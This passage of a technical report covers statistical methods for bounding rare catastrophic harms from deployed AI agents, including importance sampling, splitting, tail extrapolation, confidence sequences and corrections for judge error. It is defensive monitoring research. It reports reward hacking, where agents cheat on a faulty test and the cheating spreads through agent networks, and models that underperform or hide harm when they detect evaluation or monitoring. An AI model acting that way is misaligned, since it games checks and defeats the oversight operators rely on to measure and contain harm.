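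Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that this weakness is general. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε, however poorly the proposal matches the target. Since real convergence can take arbitrarily long, a small estimated variance can't establish that the estimate has converged. The theorem is a proof of principle, because its upper bound on that sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ when ε is 0.1. But they also found the problem in a simple simulation that reweighted flips of a fair coin to represent one with 70% heads. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, even where the actual error showed that the estimate had not converged.

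They suggest checking the largest weight's average share of the total instead, and accepting the estimate if that share is below, say, 1%. A small share is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. In their counterexample, half of the target probability lies on a single point that the sampler almost never visits. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on how unequal the observed weights are. The 100 blatant answers above all have the same weight, so this version equals 100 and gives no warning.

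### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis's main result gives the number of draws from the proposal needed for a small relative error. For a harmful answer x, let r(x) be its probability among the original model's harmful answers divided by its probability under the proposal. Let L be the average of ln r(x) over harmful answers from the original model. L is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Roughly e^L draws are necessary and sufficient, provided that ln r(x) doesn't vary much.

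The theorem has two parts, in which P is a probability over the original model's harmful answers:

- With e^(L+t) draws, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln r > L + t/2).
- With e^(L−t) draws, the chance that the estimate reaches a fraction 1 − δ of the true value is at most e^(−t/2) + P(ln r ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Too few draws therefore usually produce an estimate that is too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety metric.

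When the proposal raised the probability of every harmful answer equally, r was 10 throughout, so e^L is 10, far below the sample size of 1,000. In the example with blatant and subtle answers, r is 1 for the blatant ones and 100,000 for the subtle ones. L is then 0.9 × ln(100,000), or about 10.4, and e^L is about 32,000. A sample of 32,000 would still have a 75% chance of missing every subtle answer. In this example, e^L draws are too few because ln r varies so much that the theorem's extra terms matter.

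Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found that as the problem becomes harder and n grows, the estimate converges if and only if r(x)/n shrinks to zero for nearly all of the original model's harmful answers. In the example, n must be well above 100,000, which is also what direct sampling requires, even though the proposal makes harmful answers 10,000 times more common.

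The coin example in Chatterjee and Diaconis's preprint makes importance sampling look much worse than it is. They put the probability of at least 90 heads at about 10⁻⁴⁵, but direct calculation gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. They also put e^L for the 90% coin at about 10²⁸, when it is about 5.

Operators can't use any of these conditions to certify an estimate in practice, because calculating L requires knowing how the original model's harmful answers are distributed. If they had enough of those answers to know that, they wouldn't need importance sampling.

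### Tests on harmful requests

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. A single test can badly understate the risk of such requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave one response to each without randomness, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 random responses per request.

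For each model, the researchers built a proposal that refused less often and blended it with the original to keep the weights from becoming too uneven. They then compared estimates from 1,000 proposal responses per request with estimates from 10,000 direct ones. The estimates generally agreed, and they report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The check is weak for the rarest failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a direct sample of 10,000 responses contains one harmful response on average, and a single hit gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harmful responses, so a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 could be included only if its direct estimate was at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which 10,000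 direct responses can't test.

### Splitting

Splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. If 10% of the cases that reach each of three steps pass it, the final event has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Estimating each 10% separately takes far fewer samples than estimating the final probability directly.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model generate at least 20,000 tokens. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models:

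1. It draws 1,000 prompts from a fixed random distribution and records the length of each response.
2. It keeps the 100 prompts with the longest responses and uses the shortest of these responses as the next threshold.
3. It makes small random changes to those prompts until it has 1,000 again, rejecting any change that takes the response below the threshold.
4. It repeats the last two steps until at least 10% of the responses reach 20,000 tokens.

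For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations, and direct sampling with the same number would have produced only about one hit. If the prompts at each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 evaluations to match it. The actual reduction in evaluations is smaller because prompts derived from one another are correlated.

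Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four settings, with five runs in each. RARETRAP's average estimate fell within the direct sample's 95% interval in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they tested.

RARETRAP works best when severity rises gradually, so that a fairly long response is a step toward a very long one. In the invented service, concentrating on sessions with losses of 8 or 10 units won't help if they are no more likely than the rest to become catastrophic.

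### Splitting within a response

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split unfinished responses instead of prompts. The original model writes many responses in parallel. At set points, the method groups responses that seem to be heading in a similar direction. It then copies responses in small groups and drops some in large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size and with any grouping, but poor groups increase the variance.

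In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 responses. Liu and colleagues ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. The figures for direct sampling and for Angell and colleagues' method in the last column are calculated here from the spread, in the same way as the published gains:

| Method | Standard deviation of one run's estimate | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
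|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, random grouping | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.6 |

Even the best grouping only roughly halved the number of samples needed, and a single run was typically off by more than the quantity it was estimating. The paper reports that, for the better groupings, the average of the 40 runs was within 1% to 4% of the reference value. Much of that closeness must be luck, because the average has a standard error of about 25%. The reference value is also imprecise, because it comes from about a million direct samples, which at this rate means only 13 hits and a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000.

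Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 per 100,000. Three of the four weighted-ensemble versions estimated the new rate to within about 2% using the same samples. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low because its proposal had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of toxicity.

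### A check against one billion responses

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a much stronger reference in *PosteriorBench*. They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, and labeled all one billion with simple text rules, such as whether a response contained profanity or a Chinese character. From these they chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Even the rarest behavior appeared in about 500 responses, so its rate is known to within about 5%.

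The researchers then built proposal models in many ways and used 960 draws from each to estimate the known rates. Estimates from proposals that took little compute, such as the original model with instructions to show the behavior, were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90. The most accurate basic method, training the model on real examples of the behavior, was still off by a factor of about four after nearly four million model runs. Sampling that many responses directly would have produced about 40 examples of even the rarest behavior, for a relative error of about 16%.

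The results agree well with Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem. Of 4,968 proposals that produced the behavior often enough to qualify, 1,394 needed fewer than 960 draws according to the e^L rule. The median estimate from those 1,394 was only 7% too low. The others mostly underestimated the rate, and the underestimate grew with the number of draws a proposal needed. But Xun and colleagues could calculate L only because they had real examples from the billion responses.

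Angell and colleagues' way of altering a model did poorly here. Xun and colleagues' adaptation of it reached the required 10% hit rate on 12 of the 21 tasks and never reached it on the other nine. One possible reason is that refusing harmful requests is a trained behavior that researchers can suppress fairly easily, whereas the nine failures involved incidental habits, such as mentioning goblins or ChatGPT. A saving measured on one kind of failure therefore may not apply to another.

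### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Extreme value theory doesn't require generating the rare event at all. The operator chooses a high threshold u and studies the losses above it. In the 1970s, Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that for most common distributions, the amount by which losses exceed u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

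The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum.

The theorem guarantees the shape only in the limit, as the threshold rises. An operator has to assume that the chosen threshold is high enough and that no new kind of failure appears among losses larger than any in the sample.

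The invented service violates the second assumption. On a typical day, the sample has about 100 losses above 4.6 units, and they exceed that threshold by about 1 unit on average. The ordinary losses are exponentially distributed, so the fitted shape is about 0. Extending the curve gives a loss of about 16 units for the worst session in ten million. The standard error of the shape is about 0.1, and raising the shape to 0.2 increases the estimated loss to about 50 units. The true figure is 1,000,000, but the ordinary losses provide no evidence of it.

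Even when the tail really is a power law, small errors in its index matter a great deal. Suppose that in a different service 1% of sessions lose more than 100 units, and that losses above this point follow a power law. A sample of 10,000 sessions contains about 100 such losses. If they suggest a tail index of 1.2, the standard error is about 0.12, and the 95% interval runs from 0.96 to 1.44:

| Tail index α | Shape ξ | Sessions per day losing over 1,000,000, out of ten million | Average excess over 100 |
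|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 227 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.6 | 500 |
| 0.96 | 1.04 | 14 | infinite |

The same sample is therefore compatible with a million-unit loss every six days, with 14 such losses a day, and with an infinite mean.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues extrapolate probabilities instead of losses. They use their estimates for individual queries to forecast the highest probability of misbehavior among the many more queries a deployed model will receive. Their tail model makes the logarithm of the share of queries above a given probability p a straight-line function of −ln(ln(1/p)). In other words, the share of queries with a probability above p is about

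C · (ln(1/p))^a

where C and a come from the highest values in the evaluation. Setting this share to 1/n gives the typical highest probability among n queries:

ln(1/p_max) ≈ (C · n)^(−1/a)

The forecast depends heavily on the fitted slope a. In the following hypothetical evaluations, one query in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. They differ only in the level that one query in 100 exceeds:

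| Probability exceeded by 1 query in 100 | Probability exceeded by 1 query in 1,000 | Forecast highest probability among ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 36 in a million | 100 in a million | 0.24% |
| 10 in a million | 100 in a million | 2.3% |
| 1.9 in a million | 100 in a million | 11% |

Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts. They leave these to future work, along with tests of how well the curve fits each tail. They also note that an operator who forecasts during deployment could refine the curve as more queries arrive.

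The probability that a query produces any harmful response is hard to estimate. Angell and colleagues point out that Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in, because repeated sampling required too much compute. Importance sampling could replace that stand-in.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst query, but without fitting a curve to the tail. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

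1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if one query in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, then 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query. The formula is exact for independent queries when F is known, but an evaluation provides little information about F near or beyond the highest observed risk. In their test, forecasts from 30% of 7,725 rewritten requests matched the other 70% well. But the requests were 25 versions of each of 309 originals, split at random, so both parts included versions of the same originals. The test didn't measure how well the forecasts work for new topics.

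### From test prompts to today's traffic

All of these estimates depend on which prompts the researchers chose. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. With Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated risk of about 1 in a million, but a reworded version had a risk of 19%. In RARETRAP, replacing the small model that defines the random prompts lowered the estimated rate of repetitive output by Qwen3.8-27B from 5% to 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often a behavior occurs in deployment.

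Jones and colleagues hope that, for many risks, past queries will represent future ones. An operator could use a random sample of today's prompts, as deployment simulation does with recent conversations. Importance sampling would then reduce the uncertainty about how the model responds to each prompt, but not the uncertainty from sampling the prompts.

How much this helps depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose the hypothetical service's 100 daily catastrophes come from 10,000 prompts that each have a 1% chance of causing one. A sample of 10,000 prompts would include about ten of these, so accurate risk estimates for each prompt would reveal the problem almost every day. But if the catastrophes come from 100 prompts that always cause one, the sample has a 90% chance of including none of them, as before.

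This method also might not reduce the amount of judging. With 1,000 proposal responses for each of 10,000 prompts, the judge would have to examine ten million responses, as many as in a full day's traffic. The result would be the expected number of catastrophes rather than the number that occurred. If the expected number is 100 and sessions are independent, the actual count on a given day could easily be 80 or 120.

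Agent sessions are harder still to test because the test must also reproduce the user's replies and the tools' behavior. Angell and colleagues outline how importance sampling could extend to several turns by multiplying the weights from each turn, but they tested only single responses. The multiplied weights would tend to grow more uneven in longer sessions. Xun and colleagues note a related problem in single responses, where the KL divergence adds up over the tokens. If each turn added 1 to L, a 20-turn session would need about e²⁰, or 485 million, draws.

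## Keeping a bound valid in daily operation

The guarantees described so far apply to one sample, examined once, from a service that stays the same. A running monitor rarely meets those conditions. People check its results every day, harmful sessions arrive in groups, the judge makes mistakes, and any release can change how much harm an agent can do.

### Repeated looks

Over a year, valid daily 95% intervals should miss the true value about 18 times (5% of 365). If the daily samples are independent, the chance of a year without a miss is less than one in 100 million. The misses cause trouble when the operator acts on individual days, for example by paging an engineer whenever a lower bound crosses a limit or publishing the bound from the best day of the month.

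The simplest repair is to divide the allowed error by the number of looks. For 95% confidence that all 365 daily bounds hold, each can have a failure probability of at most 0.05/365. On a day with no hits, this correction raises the numerator in the rule of three from 3 to 8.9, and the upper bound on catastrophic sessions in the invented service from 2,995 to about 8,900. The method works regardless of how the days are related.

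For an average loss, how much the interval widens depends on how the bound behaves at high confidence. If the standard deviation is known to be 3,162, the interval from Catoni's estimator widens from ±86 to ±139, while the interval from Chebyshev's inequality widens from ±141 to about ±2,700.

### Confidence sequences

Dividing the allowed error probability among the checks makes the intervals wider than necessary when the operator keeps adding data to a single estimate, such as the average loss since a release, and checks it after every batch. Successive estimates then share most of their data, so their errors largely coincide. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, designed for this case. An ordinary 95% interval has its guarantee only at a sample size chosen in advance. Wang and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed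 mean estimation* that with a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true mean.

An operator with a confidence sequence can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason, including that the result looks good. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting intervals already have this property, because the 5% limit applies to the gambler's money ever reaching 20 units. That limit is known as Ville's inequality. But those intervals need a known maximum loss. Wang and Ramdas's method needs only an upper limit σ² on the variance:

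1. Before seeing each loss x, choose a small positive weight λ.
2. For a candidate mean m, calculate y = λ(x − m) and dampen it with Catoni's function φ(y), which equals ln(1 + y + y²/2) for positive y and is the mirror image for negative y.
3. Add up the dampened values for all sessions judged so far.
4. Keep m in the interval if the sum lies within ±(σ² · Σλ²/2 + ln(2/α)), where α is the allowed error.

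The proof uses another imaginary game. Each round multiplies the gambler's money by e^φ(y) and divides it by e^(λ²σ²/2). Since e^φ(y) is never more than 1 + y + y²/2, its average at the true mean is at most 1 + λ²σ²/2, which is no more than e^(λ²σ²/2). The gambler therefore can't expect a profit, so the chance of ever turning one unit into 40 is at most 2.5%. A mirror-image game covers the other end of the interval, so the total chance of error is at most 5%.

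Wang and Ramdas tested how often intervals missed the true value at least once during a run of 800 heavy-tailed observations. The miss rate for confidence sequences stayed within the 5% limit, while the rate for the ordinary Catoni interval exceeded it early in the run. If an operator watches an ordinary interval indefinitely, it is certain to miss eventually.

They describe the extra width as minimal. That is fair for a few hundred observations, since the sequence is only about 17% wider than the ordinary interval at 250. With their recommended weights, which shrink as data accumulate, the gap then grows. For the invented service, the approximate half-widths are:

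| Method, with σ known to be 3,162 | After one day (10,000 judged) | After one year (3.65 million judged) |
|---|---|---|
| Catoni interval, one planned look | ±86 | ±4.5 |
| Confidence sequence, recommended weights | ±164 | ±15 |
| Confidence sequence, constant weight chosen for the one-year mark | ±820 | ±4.5 |

The last row shows that an operator who knows the date of the important decision can keep the bound valid at all times, with no extra width on that date, by accepting very wide intervals early on.

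The limit on σ must still come from outside the sample, for the reason Bahadur and Savage gave. If the variance is infinite, Wang and Ramdas's extension uses a known limit on a lower moment instead. *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022) develops similar confidence sequences.

A confidence sequence also assumes a constant mean. If the mean changes, the simplest of Wang and Ramdas's sequences tracks a weighted average of all past means, and the recommended weights favor the oldest data. If the invented service's mean loss rose by 100 units on the last day of the year, the weighted average would rise by only about 0.14. The operator should therefore start a new sequence at each release and use separate daily bounds to look for sudden changes. Keeping the narrowest interval seen so far is valid only while the mean stays the same.

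### Many segments at once

A dashboard that splits results by customer, tool or country needs a separate bound for each segment. With fifty segments and a 95% interval for each, two or three intervals a day would miss the true value, or about 900 a year. Each segment also has fewer judged sessions. With 200 per segment, the upper bound for a segment without a hit is 1.5%, or 3.4% if all fifty bounds must hold at once.

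Pinterest calculates the estimates for all its segments from one daily sample, which reduces the number of labels it needs. But Dobi and colleagues count a post's views in every segment where it appeared, so one heavily weighted post can raise several estimates on the same day.

To find segments that have become worse, the operator can adjust the tests instead of the intervals. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either Holm's procedure or the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to every comparison between models, including those a user might not report. Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false alarm. With fifty segments, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged segments. It finds more real problems than Holm's,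 so it suits a list that people will investigate, while Holm's suits a public claim about a particular segment.

### Harmful sessions in clusters

Agents that share work can spread harmful behavior to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems that contained a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the previous code of six neighbors. In each network, Vaid set one agent to cheat and 64 others to submit honest code.

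On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Other experiments support a causal explanation. When Vaid changed only the shared record of teammates' work, adding one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

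Clustering varied greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. A correlation measured on one model and task may therefore poorly predict the correlation on another.

The standard correction for clusters is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

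design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of judged sessions per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between sessions in the same cluster. The interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes a 95% interval about 22.5% wider (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). In this section, the effective sample size is the number of judged sessions divided by the design effect. In an example from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), there are 25 prompts per cluster and the correlation is 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

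An operator who draws individual sessions uniformly from today's complete log doesn't need this correction for a bound on today's rate. It becomes necessary if the operator judges whole teams of agents, perhaps because a single transcript makes little sense alone. Suppose the invented service's sessions come in teams of 25, and the operator judges all the sessions in 400 random teams and finds no catastrophe:

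| Assumption about sessions in the same team | 95% upper bound on catastrophic sessions that day |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2,995 |
| Correlation of 0.1, beta-binomial model | about 6,100 |
| Correlation of 0.1, effective sample size put into the rule of three | about 10,200 |
| All catastrophic or none | about 74,600 |

The beta-binomial model lets the rate of harm vary from team to team. Kaur recommends it over putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing no hits. In this example, the shortcut gives a bound that is about two-thirds too high. But an operator can't estimate the correlation from a sample with no hits, and so has to use the last row unless they have outside evidence.

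### Counting independent incidents

Clustering also makes forecasts less certain, even when the operator examines every session. Suppose the invented service's catastrophes come in outbreaks of 100 sessions, each with a single cause, such as a cheat that spreads through a shared record. Over 30 days, the operator finds 3,000 catastrophic sessions. The 95% margin on the underlying rate would be about 3.6% if those sessions were independent, but it is about 36% because they came from only 30 outbreaks.

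The difference is larger after a quiet month. If the operator judges all 300 million sessions and finds no catastrophe, the rule of three applied to sessions gives an upper bound of one catastrophic session every ten days. Applying the rule to the 30 days without an outbreak gives an upper bound of one outbreak, or 100 catastrophic sessions, every ten days. Judging more sessions per day can't lower the second bound, because it depends on the number of days without an outbreak. Bounding future harm also requires a limit on how large an outbreak can get.

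Vaid's results show the same limitation. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbors also shared links. The experiment included 9,167 agent sessions, but Vaid reports little power to detect this difference. The power was low because the experiment compared networks, and there were only 12.

Even formulas designed for clustered data tend to understate the error when there are few clusters, such as when all of an operator's incidents come from a dozen customers. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 clusters and notes that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal 5% error rate give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

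Trials are sometimes easy to miscount. Kaur points out that a red-team expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each to the previous answer, has run only one trial. A new trial needs a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the previous trial.

Consecutive days can be dependent as well. Dobi and colleagues smooth Pinterest's daily estimates with a seven-day average, which would reduce the error by a factor of √7 if the days' errors were independent. Otherwise, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

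1 + 2 · Σ (1 − ℓ/7) · ρ_ℓ

where ρ_ℓ is the correlation between estimates ℓ days apart and the sum runs from 1 to 6. If the correlation is 0.5 for neighboring days and halves with each further day, the factor is about 2.4, and the interval should be about 1.6 times as wide. Pinterest therefore treats its formula for the smallest detectable change as a best case and checks it against past fluctuations.

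### Errors by the judge

Until now, the judge's verdict has counted as the truth. Suppose instead that human experts provide the reference, and that the judge has a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f, the share of harmless sessions it marks as harmful. If the true rate of harm is θ, the judge correctly flags a share rθ of all sessions and wrongly flags f(1 − θ). The measured rate is therefore

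measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

When harm is rare, false positives can outnumber true positives. Dobi and colleagues consider a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate when the true rate of harm is 0.1%. The judge flags 0.09% of sessions correctly and about 0.1% wrongly, so more than half of its positives are false and the measured rate is about 90% too high.

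In the invented service, where the true rate is 0.001%, the same judge would wrongly flag about ten of the 10,000 sampled sessions on a typical day and correctly flag one about every eleven days. Correcting for the false positives statistically is impractical, because people would have to check about 38 million harmless sessions to estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.001 percentage points, which is as large as the true rate. It is much easier for people to review the ten or so flagged sessions each day and discard the false positives. The operator then only has to correct for missed sessions, by dividing the upper bound by the judge's recall. With no confirmed hits and a recall of at least 80%, the bound rises from 2,995 catastrophic sessions to about 3,700.

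### Uncertainty in the error rates

The correction is exact only if r and f are known. In practice, the operator estimates them from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

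[Var(measured rate) + θ² · Var(r) + (1 − θ)² · Var(f)]/(r − f)²

When θ is small, uncertainty about recall barely matters, but uncertainty about false positives counts almost in full. Suppose a judge with an estimated recall of 90% flags 20 of 10,000 sessions. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the corrected rate is about 0.11%, and its interval depends on the calibration set:

| Evidence for the false-positive rate of 0.1% | 95% interval for the true rate |
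|---|---|
| Known exactly, along with the recall | 0.014% to 0.21% |
| 10 errors in 10,000 harmless sessions | 0% to 0.23% |
| 2 errors in 2,000 harmless sessions | 0% to 0.29% |

The last two rows assume that the recall estimate comes from 100 harmful sessions. In both, the data no longer rule out that every flag was false.

This happened in a 2020 survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) estimated that between 0.09% and 3.51% of the population had antibodies. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that the data alone were compatible with 0% if the test's false-positive rate was high enough.

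The variance formula relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful when the counts are this small. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* that both such approximations and the ordinary bootstrap may fall short of the stated coverage when prevalence is low, and they offer an exact method.

When counts are larger, a bootstrap can account for both judge error and clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for pairs of reviews of scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resamples whole papers, draws new values for the judge's error rates from binomial distributions, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. A monitoring team could resample whole users or agent teams in the same way.

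### When calibration does not carry over

All these intervals assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on today's sessions as on the calibration set. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) stresses that a larger calibration set doesn't remove this assumption. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of harmful cases changes, if the judge's errors depend only on whether a case is truly harmful.

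That condition can fail when the model being evaluated changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality by r − f, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. An error in the assumed false-positive rate grows by a factor of 1/J, which is about 11 for Gemma. Fiedler found that using one calibration for both models could make the more accurate one look worse, with high apparent confidence. In simulations with large differences in J, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one.

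An operator should recalibrate the judge after each model release. If the monitor samples suspicious sessions more heavily, the calibration sessions should be sampled and weighted the same way. Dobi and colleagues explain that the judge may be less accurate on high-risk content, in which case a validation set collected for convenience would give the wrong error rates.

### Missed severity

Missing 5% of harmful sessions makes a measured rate 5% too low, but those sessions could contain most of the total harm. Suppose that, besides its 100 catastrophes, the invented service has 900 sessions a day that lose 1,000 units each. A judge that catches all 900 but only half of the catastrophes has a recall of 95%, yet it finds only 50.9 million of the 100.9 million units of harm in these sessions.

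When the metric is total loss, the judge's recall must therefore be weighted by severity, and the operator has to measure it mainly on catastrophic sessions, which are the scarcest. If the judge catches all 30 known catastrophes in a test set, it could still be missing up to 9.5% of such cases, at 95% confidence. It could also recognize a session as harmful but record a loss of 1,000 units instead of a million, which lowers the total almost as much as missing the session.

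False positives also matter more for totals. If the judge wrongly scores one ordinary session in a sample of 10,000 as a million-unit loss, the estimated mean rises by 100 units, nine times the true value. People should therefore check every large loss before it enters the average.

### Drift

Some bounds depend on past figures that can go out of date without any visible sign. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical service uses a standard deviation of 3,162 from a thorough audit last year, and catastrophes have since become ten times as severe. The true mean is now about 101. On a day with no catastrophe in the sample, Catoni's method still gives about 1 ± 86, which excludes the true mean. With a correct limit on the standard deviation, now about 31,600, the interval would be about ±860.

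A release can immediately change the cap on how much an agent can lose. If it raises the cap from 10,000 units to 100,000, the upper bound on the average loss after a sample with no catastrophe rises from about 4 to about 31. The operator should therefore recalculate the bound whenever the permission settings change. A fitted tail index is harder to keep current because each day adds few extreme losses.

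General drift tests are unlikely to detect changes in the tail. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose comparing a model's current responses with a baseline. One of their measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each kind of response and runs from 0 to 1. If catastrophes in the invented service became ten times as frequent, the distance would be only 0.00009, although the mean loss would rise from 11 to 101. Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that tail events may go unobserved. Their measures are better suited to detecting changes in common behavior, which can still show an operator that old calibration data no longer apply.

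A change in the monitor can shift the metric even if the content stays the same. Dobi and colleagues tested several models as labelers and found that, for one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, so switching from Gemini to Claude would have reduced the number of violations found. They recommend keeping the model version fixed where possible and testing every update on expert-labeled examples. They also report that, for many policies, labeling decisions and changes in topic cause more of the daily fluctuation than sampling error does, and a larger sample reduces only the sampling error.

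A Clopper–Pearson bound on the rate of events that the judge would flag today is much less vulnerable to drift, because it uses only today's sample. That sample must still be drawn at random from a complete log.

### Systems that behave differently when examined

Random sampling works because selecting a session doesn't change what happened in it. If an agent can tell which sessions the judge will see, it could behave well in those and badly in the rest. The bound would then hold only for the judged sessions, however many there were.

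Kaur raises this problem for safety tests, citing evidence that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. More tests may add little evidence of safety, because a single tendency to behave well under test could explain all the results.

Unlike a test, a monitor can select sessions after they end. The operator should select them at random from stored logs and keep anything that could reveal the selection, such as a delay or an extra tool call, out of the live session. This removes the difference between examined and unexamined sessions. An agent that expects monitoring could still hide harm in every transcript, which would lower the judge's recall.

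### Checking the whole procedure

An operator can test many of these assumptions by running the metric on data with a known answer. No published procedure appears to combine the following steps for AI monitoring. The closest is a simulation in which Dobi and colleagues drew 500 samples at each sample size and recorded the bias and spread of their estimates.

1. **Judge a complete reference set.** At ten cents a judgment, 200,000 randomly chosen past sessions from the invented service would cost $20,000. People should check the flagged sessions and a random sample of the others.
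2. **Replay the metric.** Draw 2,000 samples from the reference set, exactly as the live monitor would, and calculate the interval each time. This measures the coverage to within about one percentage point. If the live monitor samples whole teams, the replay should too. For a confidence sequence, replay the data in order and count a run as a failure if the interval ever misses.
3. **Plant synthetic tail events.** Add catastrophic losses to the reference set, recalculate the answer and repeat the replay. Vary how common and severe the events are, whether they come in clusters, and whether the proxy gives them low scores.
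4. **Plant complete transcripts.** Send realistic records of catastrophic sessions through the judge, mixed with ordinary ones, to measure its recall. Kaur calls the equivalent in red-teaming a positive control and observes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the detection rate.

The replay has an advantage over the diagnostic that splits a single sample, because it compares each sample with rows outside it. The planted events are still essential. A reference set of 200,000 sessions from the invented service would have about a 14% chance of containing no catastrophe, and the replay would then show good coverage for an interval that fails on live traffic. With planted losses, the expected coverage for samples of 10,000 is:

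| Bound under test | No catastrophes | 1 in 100,000 sessions loses a million | 1 in 100,000 sessions loses a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
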